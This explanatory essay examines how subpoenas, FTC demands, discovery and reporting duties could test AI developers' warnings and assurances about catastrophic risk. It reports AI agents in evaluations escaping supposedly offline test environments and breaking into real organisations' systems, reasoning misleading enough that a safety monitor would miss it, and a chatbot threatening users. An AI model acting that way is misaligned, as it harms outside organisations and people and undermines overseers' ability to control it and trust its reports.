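# Using subpoenas and compelled disclosure to test AI developers' claims about catastrophic risk

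## What AI developers say about catastrophic risk and how a government can demand evidence

Compelled disclosure is any legal duty to hand over information, whether under a specific demand, such as a subpoena, or a standing rule that requires a company to report. Governments have used it for more than a century on railways, banks, drug makers and oil companies. They are now using it on the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence, partly for the unusual purpose of finding out whether those companies' statements about catastrophic risk are credible.

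AI developers and their staff warn that AI may cause a catastrophe, meaning mass death or very large damage. They also say that they have assessed a risk or have it under control. Outsiders can check little of this because most of the evidence is inside the companies, in test records, internal messages and models that the public cannot yet use.

### The warnings of September 2026

On Tuesday 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, and gave his reasons on the social network X. He wrote that AI's builders "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end of the decade". In the post, quoted at length in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon denied that this was marketing. He said that executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but that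 he hears "the same people express fear privately". He had spent three years at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he complained that the safety work at both companies cannot withstand the pressure of the race between them, but he did not call it fake.

Coxon had just resigned and spoke only for himself, but most of what he wrote was about other people's beliefs, and some of those people answered. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (research on making AI systems act as people intend), replied within a day that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and added: "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He also said that in his view Anthropic was doing its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence,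 meaning AI far more capable than any person. The Next Web points out that the figure was his own and not a company forecast; Anthropic had not responded to the resignation as a company at that point. His statement about the missing plan is harder to treat as private opinion, because he leads the work it describes. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising very capable systems, wrote: "In general, the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are."

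The chief executive, Dario Amodei, followed with an essay on his personal website, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which CP24 reported on 12 September in *Anthropic CEO calls for ‘pacing the frontier’ of AI race* (2026). "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," Amodei wrote. He wanted companies to take enough time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators to confirm that they had. He did not ask for a halt to training. Most of the essay argues a personal view in the first person, but one passage commits Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators immediate, continuing access, much like that of employees.

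Amodei had signed a milder version in July, in which more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build tools for slowing development if that ever became necessary. Fortune (2026) lists Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, among the signatories.

Politicians disagreed about the warnings. BNN Bloomberg's *More U.S. lawmakers seek new AI rules* (2026) describes alarm in both parties, though President Donald Trump said he did not share it. In *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026), a senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong." Other critics doubted the motive behind the warnings more than the forecast. *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, reports that both companies stood to gain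 from the alarm because they were seeking influence over regulation before the midterm elections and new capital from planned share listings. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, for example in war.

The charge of salesmanship fits Coxon badly, because he left two months before his shares would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation." This is fair evidence that he meant what he wrote, but weaker evidence that the colleagues who stayed, and who may hold shares, are sincere. It doesn't show whether AI will kill anyone. Axios wrote that the warnings deserved attention but were "impossible to validate or appraise". Calls to investigate the warnings under existing law followed, and in October the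 Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic.

### The incidents of July and August 2026

The warnings came after a summer in which several developers had admitted that their models broke into other organisations' computers during testing. Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had got into some of its systems, but it did not know which model the agent used. OpenAI identified the models on 21 July, according to a chronology by the software developer Simon Willison. It named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, and said it had deliberately reduced their safeguards for an evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) quotes the company calling the episode "an unprecedented cyber incident".

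Anthropic then searched its own records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports that a review of 141,006 evaluation runs found three incidents, across six runs, in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test that should have had no connection and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's systems. On 4 August the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, reported a separate case from its own testing of a Claude model. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that the testers in that case had deliberately allowed internet access. Meta disclosed a breach on 5 August, which CBS News' *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* counted as the third such admission in recent weeks. Meta's statement, which Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model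 Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) carried from Reuters, described a breach "in a manner similar to previously reported instances with other companies".

The public knows these events almost entirely through the companies' own accounts. OpenAI's account can be checked against a second set of records, because Hugging Face detected its intruder, reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and published before OpenAI came forward. Even so, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as saying that OpenAI should share "far more details of what happened". In Anthropic's case, no victim had complained. The company had reached two of the three organisations by 30 July, and neither had noticed anything. If Anthropic had not looked, or had not published, a regulator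 would have had nothing to ask about.

On 9 September Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident, dating from January, in a set of transcripts that its July review had missed. It had found the gap in August while collecting material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. It then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and reported no further case of similar or greater severity. METR has since agreed with Anthropic to run its own investigation, initially for eight weeks, with wide access to transcripts and to employees, who may share confidential information. This is much more access than most outsiders get, but METR has it under a contract and had no right to demand it.

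### Five kinds of claim

A useful demand for evidence addresses a particular claim, because no company could answer a request to "prove that AI is dangerous." Developers' claims fall into five kinds that call for different evidence.

Nothing in Anthropic's files could confirm Hubinger's catastrophe forecast of "more than 10%", because there is no record of past AI extinctions from which to calculate a rate. The files could show how he arrived at the number, or whether the company plans around anything like it. Amodei's forecast is more specific. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of AI agents as badly behaved as the one that attacked Hugging Face could be able to take over the whole internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That period ends in September 2027, but capability tests can provide evidence sooner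 because the forecast is about what such a swarm would be able to do.

Claims about present capabilities are easier to verify. In the same essay, Amodei states that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI is increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. This has already happened inside a handful of companies, and they have the figures on what share of research their models now do, how long each improvement took, and how successive models scored on internal tests.

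Developers also give accounts of incidents, such as OpenAI's statement of 21 July and Anthropic's of 30 July. Investigators can check these accounts line by line against logs and transcripts, provided that the company kept the records and someone searches all of them.

Claims that safeguards work are the most common form of assurance. Anthropic wrote on 30 July that the protections on its publicly available models "would have blocked the behaviors identified", in a post that described no test of that claim. In September, it reported tests showing that the filters against hacking on one of its released models would have stopped the three main incidents, and that a different safeguard, in its coding product, would have stopped two of them. A new monitor that reads a model's written reasoning after the event would have missed one of the three because the reasoning was misleading. The July claim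 held for one safeguard but not for another, so an investigator has reason to ask which safeguard a company means.

The last kind of claim is a commitment about conduct. "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now," Amodei wrote of the embedded evaluators. A promise is neither true nor false when it is made, but an investigator can look for evidence of whether the company intended to keep it and, later, whether it did. That evidence could include a signed agreement, working accounts for the evaluators, and a list of what they asked for and did not get. Such checks matter because Anthropic dropped a commitment in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rulebook, in February 2026, according to The Next Web.

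Forecasts of catastrophe are warnings, and claims about safeguards are assurances. The other kinds of claim can be either, and one document often contains both warnings and assurances. In its September post, for example, Anthropic calls the incidents serious but also says that such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use.

### Sincerity, basis and truth

A test of any claim may look for three things: whether the speaker believes it (sincerity), what evidence the speaker had when making it (basis), and whether it is correct (truth). In everyday argument, people confuse these, treating honest fear as proof of danger or a financial motive as proof that there is no danger.

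Anthropic retracted much of its first account of three incidents involving its own models. On 30 July, the company judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. A test environment had been misconfigured and the models had been told they had no internet access, so, the company said, they mistook real systems for parts of a simulation. Six weeks later, Anthropic thought the models' reasoning had leaned towards the conclusion that the internet was simulated despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and that the models had been reckless in pursuit of their task. The company wrote that, "in retrospect", it should not have made "such strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said".

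Nothing public suggests that Anthropic's staff doubted the July account when they published it. The company described it as its current understanding and later corrected it unprompted. But outsiders have not seen the drafts or the internal discussion, which would show whether any employee objected at the time. The evidence behind the account was thin. Staff published it a week after starting their review on 23 July, and they relied on what the models had written while working to determine what the models believed. The account's central explanation was at best incomplete.

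If a regulator had demanded every relevant document on 1 August, it could have learned how little evidence supported the explanation and whether anyone had disagreed. It would probably not have found the error, because no document yet described it. Anthropic's researchers found it by restarting the models from points in the middle of the recorded runs, changing the evidence the models were given and observing what they did. They also examined the models' internal activity. Documents are good evidence of what a company knew, but someone has to run the model to find out what the company does not yet know.

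In the September warnings, Coxon says that senior people are more frightened in private than in public, and Marks says that fear rises with rank. These are factual claims about identifiable people, so emails, board papers and sworn testimony could support or refute them. The same records would show part of the basis for the warnings, such as any internal estimate of how likely a loss of control is and the experiments behind it. They would do little to settle whether the chance of extinction is 10%.

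### The legal instruments

American law offers several ways to get such records, and they differ in who may use them and in what has to happen first.

| Instrument | Who may use it | What it obtains | What follows a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Courts and lawyers in a pending case, grand juries, many agencies, legislative committees | Documents or testimony | A court can order compliance and punish disobedience as contempt; Congress can also refer the matter for prosecution |
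| Civil investigative demand | The FTC, the Justice Department, many state attorneys general | Documents, written answers or testimony before any lawsuit | The agency asks a court for an order; defying the order is contempt |
| Study order, or 6(b) order | The FTC | Written answers and reports for a study | Daily penalties after a notice of default, and a possible court order |
| Standing reporting duty | A legislature, or a regulator acting under a statute | Whatever the rule lists, on a schedule or after an event | Usually a fine or a lawsuit by the enforcing authority |
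| Court discovery | The parties to a lawsuit | Documents, written answers and sworn testimony relevant to the case | The judge can order production, then impose sanctions, up to deciding the case against the party that refuses |

A subpoena is a legal order to produce documents or to testify. An agency normally cannot jail or fine a company for ignoring its subpoena. It has to ask a judge to order compliance, and only defying that order is contempt of court. Recipients know this, and much of what happens after a subpoena is negotiation over how many employees' files to search and for which years. When a witness defies a congressional committee, the full House or Senate can also vote to hold the witness in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. A congressional subpoena must serve a legislative purpose, such as preparing a law or overseeing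 an agency, and Congress may not use one simply to punish.

The civil investigative demand is the FTC's usual tool for investigating a suspected deceptive practice, meaning a statement or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. A commissioner must sign the demand, which must describe the conduct under investigation and the law it may violate. The recipient can petition the Commission to narrow or cancel it. State attorneys general have similar powers under their own consumer laws, and enforce them in state courts.

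The FTC does not need to suspect wrongdoing to issue a study order. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it require companies to answer written questions so that it can understand an industry. These studies are often slow. The Commission sent such orders to nine social media and video companies in December 2020 and published its staff's report in September 2024. AI developers would go through several generations of models in that time.

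When companies have a standing duty to report, the government doesn't have to wait for someone to become suspicious before it gets information. California and the European Union have both created such duties for AI developers, but they cover only what legislators thought to list.

Discovery, the exchange of evidence between the sides in a lawsuit, is open to private parties as well as governments. It can include individual employees' messages and hours of questioning under oath. But a party first needs a legal claim, usually one strong enough to survive an early motion to dismiss, and the judge will limit discovery to what is relevant to that claim and proportionate to the stakes. Much of the material stays between the parties unless one of them files it in court or uses it at trial.

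All these instruments make false statements legally riskier. A post on a company's website is not under oath, but knowingly lying to a federal agency about something material is a crime, and so is destroying documents to obstruct its investigation. A company that repeats its public assurance in a sworn answer therefore takes a risk that it did not take the first time. If it words the answer more cautiously than the assurance, the investigator can learn from the difference.

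### The test in *United States v. Morton Salt*

When a company resists an agency's demand for information, US courts start from *United States v. Morton Salt Co.*, a 1950 Supreme Court decision. The FTC had ordered a group of salt producers to stop fixing prices, and an appeals court had upheld the order. The FTC then told the producers to file detailed reports showing that they were complying. They refused and called the demand a fishing expedition.

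The Court sided with the Commission. Justice Robert Jackson compared an agency's power to investigate with that of a grand jury, which needs no proof of a crime to start asking questions. He wrote that an agency can investigate merely on suspicion that the law is being violated, "or even just because it wants assurance that it is not." A demand is lawful if the inquiry is within the agency's authority, the demand is not too indefinite, and the information is reasonably relevant to the inquiry.

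The test sets a low bar for the agency, which does not have to show that a company's warning is insincere or that its safeguards fail, because the demand is meant to find that out. When the demand concerns AI catastrophe, authority is the condition the agency is most likely to have trouble meeting. The FTC polices unfair and deceptive conduct in commerce, among other things, and has no general mandate to assess risks to human survival. Its lawyers would have to connect the statement at issue to something within the agency's authority, which is easier for an assurance to customers that a product is safe than for a researcher's post about the next decade.

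Whether a request is definite enough depends largely on how it is drafted. A request for "all documents about AI risk" would cover much of the daily correspondence at a company such as Anthropic, and a judge might well narrow it. A request for the analysis behind the 30 July sentence on safeguards, and for the names of those who approved it, would be hard to call vague. Its relevance then depends on how the agency has described its inquiry.

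Later decisions added some protection for recipients. In *United States v. Powell* (1964), the Supreme Court said judges should not enforce a demand made for an improper purpose, such as harassment. In *FTC v. Texaco* (1977), a federal appeals court in Washington said a demand is too burdensome only if compliance threatens to seriously disrupt the company's normal business. A developer that received a demand because of its warnings could also argue that the agency was punishing it for speech protected by the First Amendment.

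### Privilege and trade secrets

Even when a demand passes the test, a developer may be able to withhold some material. Privilege allows it to withhold certain communications, chiefly those between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. A related rule protects material that a party or its lawyers prepare because they expect a lawsuit, though a court may order some of it produced if the other side has a substantial need for it and cannot get the equivalent another way. A corporation cannot refuse to hand over documents on the ground that they might incriminate it, because only individuals have that right.

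In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that attorney-client privilege let Upjohn withhold from the tax authorities what its managers had told its lawyers about payments to foreign officials. The Court also said that the privilege covers communications but not the underlying facts, so the government could still question the managers itself. An AI developer could therefore withhold its lawyer's memo on whether a safety claim was misleading, but not the test results the memo discusses.

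A company may or may not be able to withhold a report on an incident that its lawyers commissioned. After a hacker stole customer data from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's law firm hired the security company Mandiant to report on the breach. Customers sued, and in 2020 a federal court in Virginia ordered the bank to give them the report, because the bank would have commissioned much the same work for ordinary business reasons. By that reasoning, a developer that routinely reviews its models' misbehaviour would struggle to withhold a review just by having a lawyer commission it. Other courts may disagree, and congressional committees maintain that they need not honour attorney-client privilege at all.

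A trade secret is information that has economic value because competitors do not know it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. For an AI developer, this can include training methods, the design of internal tests, and a model's weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned). Trade-secret status seldom excuses a company from answering a demand for information, and mainly affects who else may see the answer. A judge can restrict documents to the opposing side's lawyers and experts, and the FTC Act bars the Commission from publishing trade secrets it collects. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto Co.* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a government that promises confidentiality and then discloses a company's secrets may owe the company compensation.

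Developers sometimes have better reasons for secrecy than competition. On 9 October, Anthropic described a further group of less severe cases, some of them involving US government websites. It left out the names of the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems (Anthropic, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, 2026). It had told the White House and each agency involved. An official with a subpoena could obtain the omitted information, but might have to keep it from the public for the same reasons. Congress is a partial exception because the FTC Act's confidentiality rules do not let the Commission deny congressional committees access to material it has gathered, though it must notify the company when it hands the material over.

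## The proposal to investigate extinction warnings under existing law

Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Joe Biden, thought the discussion of new legal regimes for AI was distracting people from existing laws. On 13 September 2026, five days after Coxon resigned, she wrote on X that law enforcers "already have authority to charge companies and their CEOs" over dangerous, unvetted or defective products (Wright, 2026, *A Reminder From Lina Khan*). She repeated the argument in an op-ed, *There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books to Check the A.I. Giants*, which she discussed on NPR on 1 October (Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers, 2026, *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*), and again on ABC television on 4 October.

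### What Khan asked for

The September post contained an unusual legal theory. The FTC Act bans "unfair methods of competition", and Khan suggested that the ban could cover a developer that acts dangerously while "aware that doing so may compel rivals to do the same". She quoted *FTC v. R. F. Keppel & Bro.*, a 1934 Supreme Court decision about a candy maker that sold children sweets in packages that worked as a small lottery. Competitors who thought this was wrong lost sales until they copied it. The Court sided with the FTC and condemned competition that makes rivals lose business unless they take up "a practice which they are under a powerful moral compulsion not to adopt".

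AI developers often describe their own race in much the same way. A company that says publicly that it cannot slow down alone because rivals would overtake it has supplied part of the case Khan outlined. Because she used the word "aware", internal papers about competitors would also be relevant. But applying reasoning about penny candy to the pace of AI research would be a large extension. The FTC would have to name a particular practice, such as releasing a model before finishing its safety tests, and show that one company's use of it had pushed others to adopt it.

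On ABC, Khan concentrated on the summer's intrusions. In ABC News' *'This Week' Transcript 10-4-26* (2026), she said executives admit to "effectively developing malfunctioning products" yet present themselves as helpless. She listed the areas of law she thought applied: product liability, consumer protection, tort, cybersecurity breaches and public nuisance. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm from defective products, and tort law more generally makes people pay for harm they cause carelessly or on purpose. A public nuisance is an unreasonable interference with something the public shares, such as clean water. American states have used public nuisance law against opioid makers.

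The interviewer, George Stephanopoulos, objected that AI leaders do not intend their agents to go rogue. Khan answered that a pattern of dangerous behaviour raises "very serious questions" when the developer carries on in the same way without full guardrails. She cited as precedent the cases the FTC brought, while she was there, against companies with inadequate cybersecurity. The comparison fits the intrusions well, because a company can fail to take reasonable precautions without wanting anyone to break in.

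She then called for investigations into "what's even really going on behind the curtain here". ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) reports that her reason was a conflict she saw between chief executives' statements that their agents had gone rogue and press accounts in which the companies were "very much on notice that their systems could act like this". She said an investigation should establish what liability existing law creates for the companies and "maybe even for the specific executives". IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure* (2026) quotes this passage in full.

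Khan was therefore asking what the companies knew before the incidents. Documents are good evidence of this because earlier test results, bug reports and messages from worried staff all carry dates. The timing may matter a good deal in OpenAI's case. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that OpenAI's agents had attacked RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages, two months before they attacked Hugging Face. The first attack gave the company notice of the danger before the second if its staff understood the attack when it happened, but not if they found it only when they went back through their logs.

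Khan's argument in the ABC interview doesn't depend on forecasts of human extinction, since the intrusions happened however likely a catastrophe is. She did not ask for the evidence behind the forecasts or say whether she believed them. Besides enforcement of existing law, she wanted Congress to pass new laws, as it had for railroads, pharmaceuticals and nuclear power. She doubted that the FTC under President Trump would investigate seriously.

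### Others who want existing law enforced

Wimbish and Dayen (2026) made a similar case in *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the American Prospect, a left-leaning magazine, two days after Khan's post. The subheading reads "Why panic when you could just use existing laws?" They think mass panic is a terrible setting for making policy. They also distrust Amodei's motive for proposing a slowdown, because Anthropic and OpenAI are spending investors' money very fast and slower development might help their finances. Amodei had also suggested that the biggest companies should be free to coordinate, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were reportedly setting up their own standards body, which Wimbish and Dayen call "cartelization".

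An investigator could look into the financial explanation by checking board papers and spending forecasts to see whether executives discussed a slowdown as a way to save money, and whether they did so before or after the safety concerns arose. But evidence of such a discussion would not prove that the fear was false, because a company can want to slow down for both reasons.

Supporters of enforcing existing law disagree about the extinction warnings. Alvaro Bedoya, a former FTC commissioner who served with Khan, dismissed talk of AI wiping out humanity as a "hyperbolic strawman" used to justify what looked to him like a cartel. Ahmed (2026), in *Behind the AI ‘Extinction’ Power Bid*, likewise calls the warnings unproven and argues that companies are using them to restrict smaller rivals. The law professor Zephyr Teachout takes the companies at their word and uses their statements against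 them, writing in The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026) that they keep announcing that they are on track to build "illegally dangerous products capable of mass destruction".

A regulator demanding the evidence behind an extinction forecast would have to combine Khan's method with a doubt like Bedoya's or an accusation like Teachout's. Khan gives a good reason to investigate what developers knew about misbehaving agents, and some of the same files would be relevant to the forecasts. For instance, if a developer raised its internal estimate of the risk of losing control after an agent escaped from a test, a request about the escape might well turn up that estimate. A request about the forecast alone would have a weaker legal basis, since most of the laws Khan lists deal with products and conduct.

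Most of these laws also apply after the harm has occurred. Someone who has suffered a loss sues and obtains documents through discovery, but nobody would be left to sue after an extinction. Courts can sometimes stop a threatened nuisance in advance, but they generally require strong proof that the harm is coming, which nobody has for extinction from AI. Consumer protection law suits the purpose better because it lets an agency demand documents before any lawsuit.

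Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) raise a more general objection in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*. The title adapts the programmers' term "technical debt", which refers to shortcuts that get software shipped on time but make later changes harder. Ramzanali and Lenhart think governments build up "regulatory debt" when they stretch laws written for other purposes and industries to cover new technologies. They want Congress to rebuild the system and create a new expert agency. Teachout is wary of that kind of remedy. She accuses the companies of seeking a regulator for AI alone, along with immunity from the laws on collusion and a federal override of state laws.

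The FTC can already demand a developer's files, but choosing the right experiment to request and judging whether its result supports the company's statement require people who know how such models behave. A new agency could hire them, but Congress would have to pass a law first. The companies' records from summer 2026 are available to investigators now, if the companies have kept them.

### The sincerity dilemma

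Some critics think they can judge the warnings without any documents. The computer scientist Cal Newport compares *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic report about AI systems that improve themselves beyond human control, to a glossy paper from Ford warning that its F-150 pickup trucks might soon burst into flames, but that it can do nothing while "less cautious" carmakers exist. In *Dear AI Companies*, he calls this kind of publicity "doom trolling". He argues that companies must stop immediately and use everything they have to stop the other labs if they believe the warnings, and that otherwise they are "laundering the anxiety of millions" for the benefit of a few large shareholders.

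Nicolas Kayser-Bril of AlgorithmWatch, a European organisation that investigates automated decision-making, is fairly sure that the warnings serve the companies. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) begins with the tobacco executives who met at the Plaza Hotel in New York in December 1953 and decided to ask for more research, a tactic that later industries copied. AI companies instead talk up future dangers, which he thinks makes present ones, such as discrimination and deepfakes, seem minor. He points out that Elon Musk and other executives called for a moratorium on new language models in March 2023, but none of them observed it. The European Union was then negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the industry's profits.

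This evidence is circumstantial. It shows that the warnings were useful to the companies and that executives did not act on one of the warnings, but not what the executives thought. Kayser-Bril himself considers a secret agreement among the executives unlikely. Executives who feared AI might also ignore a moratorium once they saw their rivals ignoring it.

Newport's claim that sincere companies would stop has a similar weakness. A developer may believe both that AI could kill everyone and that its own withdrawal would make this more likely. Suppose, using invented figures, that it puts the chance of catastrophe at 12% if it stays and 15% if it leaves the field to less careful rivals. Staying is then the lesser evil by its own estimate, even though 12% is appalling. Hubinger's figure of more than 10% corresponds to only one of these two numbers, so nobody can infer from it whether Anthropic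 should stop. Newport's Ford example obscures this problem, because Ford can prevent a truck fire by not building the truck, but a rival's model could still cause the catastrophe if Anthropic closed.

The lesser-evil argument is suspiciously convenient, since it lets a company do what it would do for profit anyway. Every developer can also use it, and if all of them do, they may produce a race that each would have preferred to avoid. The argument depends on three factual claims: that rivals would not slow down too, that the company's safety work makes a real difference, and that its presence doesn't speed everyone up. Coxon's complaint about safety work at Anthropic and OpenAI counts against the second claim.

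A regulator could ask a developer for any analysis of what would happen if it stopped, and whether rivals followed when it delayed a release for safety reasons. If a company had relied on the lesser-evil argument for years without examining it in writing, that would be a reason to take the argument less seriously.

A reader who commented on Newport's post gave a less flattering explanation for why a company might carry on, writing that fossil-fuel companies in the 1970s knew their business posed grave risks to humanity and continued because it was profitable. On this view, the people who run AI companies can be both frightened and greedy, which would be a serious moral charge but a different one from lying.

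If the companies do not believe their warnings, Newport is right that they are misleading people. But this is difficult to apply to a whole company. Anthropic's many employees may hold very different estimates, and someone who privately thinks the risk is 1% can exaggerate it without inventing it. An insincere warning could also be correct. Newport leaves out what may be the most common case, in which a person honestly believes a warning but has little evidence for it, and examining motives would not reveal this.

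### Alexander's reply and the survey of researchers

The blogger Scott Alexander answered the charge of salesmanship on 15 October in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026). He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried as those inside, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb".

For the first point, Alexander cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics without company ties. More than half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, at 10% or higher. About 72% wanted AI safety research to have a higher priority. He also cites well-known individuals. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning, left Google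 in 2023 to warn about the technology, and has put the chance that it will destroy humanity at 10% to 50%. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, which could have cost him $2 million in shares. Yann LeCun, who shared the award with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried.

The history of Amodei's views is stronger evidence of sincerity than the survey. In October 2013 he discussed the risk of superintelligence in a conversation with a 62-page transcript. He did not work in the technology industry then, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed. In July 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which developers would neglect safety, and that he hoped they could cooperate. That year, according to a New Yorker article that Alexander quotes, Amodei hired a policy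 adviser, Page Hedley, who proposed a coalition of AI labs to avert a "catastrophic" race. Hedley recalled that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

Amodei is unlikely to have invented his fear to help sell shares in 2026, since it dates from 2013. His proposal for a slowdown also closely resembles what he was asking for nine years earlier. The case for sincerity is weaker for "the companies" in general. Amodei's record is not evidence of what anyone else believes, and Hedley's memory of Brockman suggests that two senior people at the same company regarded the same danger quite differently. An investigator would still have reason to ask who approved a particular warning and what that person thought of it.

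Alexander's evidence does not establish what the warnings are based on, and the early dates make that question more pressing. Amodei could not have drawn on Anthropic's test results in 2013, because there were none, so his worry must have rested on general arguments about what a very capable machine would do. Most of the researchers in the survey had no access to companies' internal evidence either. The belief is old and widespread, but neither fact shows that the companies' files support it. The files might show that experiments have since strengthened the case, or that the estimates have hardly changed in a decade even though the models have changed completely.

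The survey is also limited because it counts opinions, and researchers who read the same papers and talk to one another may share the same mistake. In their book *AI Snake Oil*, the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object to any such estimate: "We have no past data to calibrate our predictions." If they are right, asking 1,580 people doesn't improve the estimate of the danger, though it does give a better picture of what researchers fear.

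### Evidence as the first aim of policy

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that when nobody outside the companies has good evidence, governments should start with rules that make developers produce it. Companies decide which experiments to run and which results to publish, so a government that waits for evidence lets them control when it knows enough to act. The researchers think ignorance is a reason to pass such rules quickly.

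Casper and colleagues give Bing Chat, which Microsoft announced in February 2023, as an example of selective disclosure. The chatbot sometimes took on aggressive personas and threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problems but never published a report on the choices that had caused them, so other developers could not learn from the failure. Casper and colleagues add that some harms are harder to measure than others, and that a good record can be misleading. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it was destroyed on its tenth in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting the warnings before the final launch.

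The argument depends on the difference between substantive and process regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, for example by banning a use. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to assess risks and keep records. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a requirement to print nutrition labels is process regulation. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can justify postponing a ban, but they think it is a reason to require records sooner, because the records reduce the uncertainty.

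Casper and colleagues list 15 measures that would produce evidence without assuming that any particular risk is real. Developers would register their most capable systems, report on their own risk assessments, pay for independent ones, and disclose serious incidents. Authorities would receive the full documents, and the public would receive a redacted version. The law would protect whistleblowers. In February 2025, they compared seven jurisdictions and found nine of the measures in force in the European Union and only one, a government AI institute, in the United States.

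Such reporting duties could require a developer to estimate the risk of losing control of its models and explain its method. Khan's investigations could not, because a subpoena covers only existing documents, and a developer that never made an estimate can truthfully reply that it has none. The estimate might still be inaccurate, but a government would at least know what the developer's warning or assurance was based on.

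### The case for waiting for demonstrated risk

Several people whom Casper and colleagues quote argue that lawmakers should act on demonstrated danger. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic AI risk, and insisted on "empirical evidence and science". Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat in Congress, and several colleagues had told him that there was "little scientific evidence" of mass casualties from advanced models. Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted governments to keep to existing rules until they understood AI's marginal risk, the danger it adds to that of ordinary computer systems.

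These positions have more behind them than a wish to delay. Someone can imagine a catastrophe from almost any new technology, and a government that acted on every forecast would impose large and certain costs to prevent harms that mostly would not happen. The largest companies are often best able to bear those costs, which is why Bedoya and Ahmed suspect them of welcoming the alarm. Casper and colleagues reply that calls for more evidence have a bad history in the tobacco and fossil-fuel industries. They add that *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, a prominent call for high standards of proof, did not disclose that five of its 17 authors had ties to companies. The undisclosed ties are a fair reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute its argument.

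The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. The 17 researchers asked for strong evidence before "highly committal" policies, but they also favoured a registry, testing and incident reporting, though without specifying what regulators should do. The two sides differ mainly over how burdensome compelled disclosure is. Casper and colleagues regard the downside of registration as some unnecessary paperwork. This is plausible for a form that a company fills in once, but less so for an investigation that searches executives' messages for months, especially when the official in charge has political reasons to investigate one company rather than another.

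When Lofgren and Newsom wrote in 2024, the harms under discussion were largely hypothetical. The intrusions of 2026 are documented and have named victims, so even someone who insists on demonstrated risk has grounds to ask how they happened and whether the safeguards now work. Someone who wants proof of mass casualties before restricting AI development can consistently support an investigation while opposing a slowdown, because the intrusions are not evidence of mass casualties.

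### The risk of punishing candour

Companies may say less if investigators demand proof of their claims. Anthropic's July incidents became public because the company searched its own records and published what it found. If such a search leads to a year of subpoenas, other companies' lawyers may advise against searching.

A public warning can also hurt a company in court. In many negligence cases the injured party must show that the harm was foreseeable, and a developer that has described the danger on its own website can hardly deny having foreseen it. Teachout's article gives an idea of how a hostile lawyer would use such statements. Newport wants companies to stop warning and instead affirm that they do not intend to cause existential damage. The public would be no better able to check that assurance than the warning it replaced.

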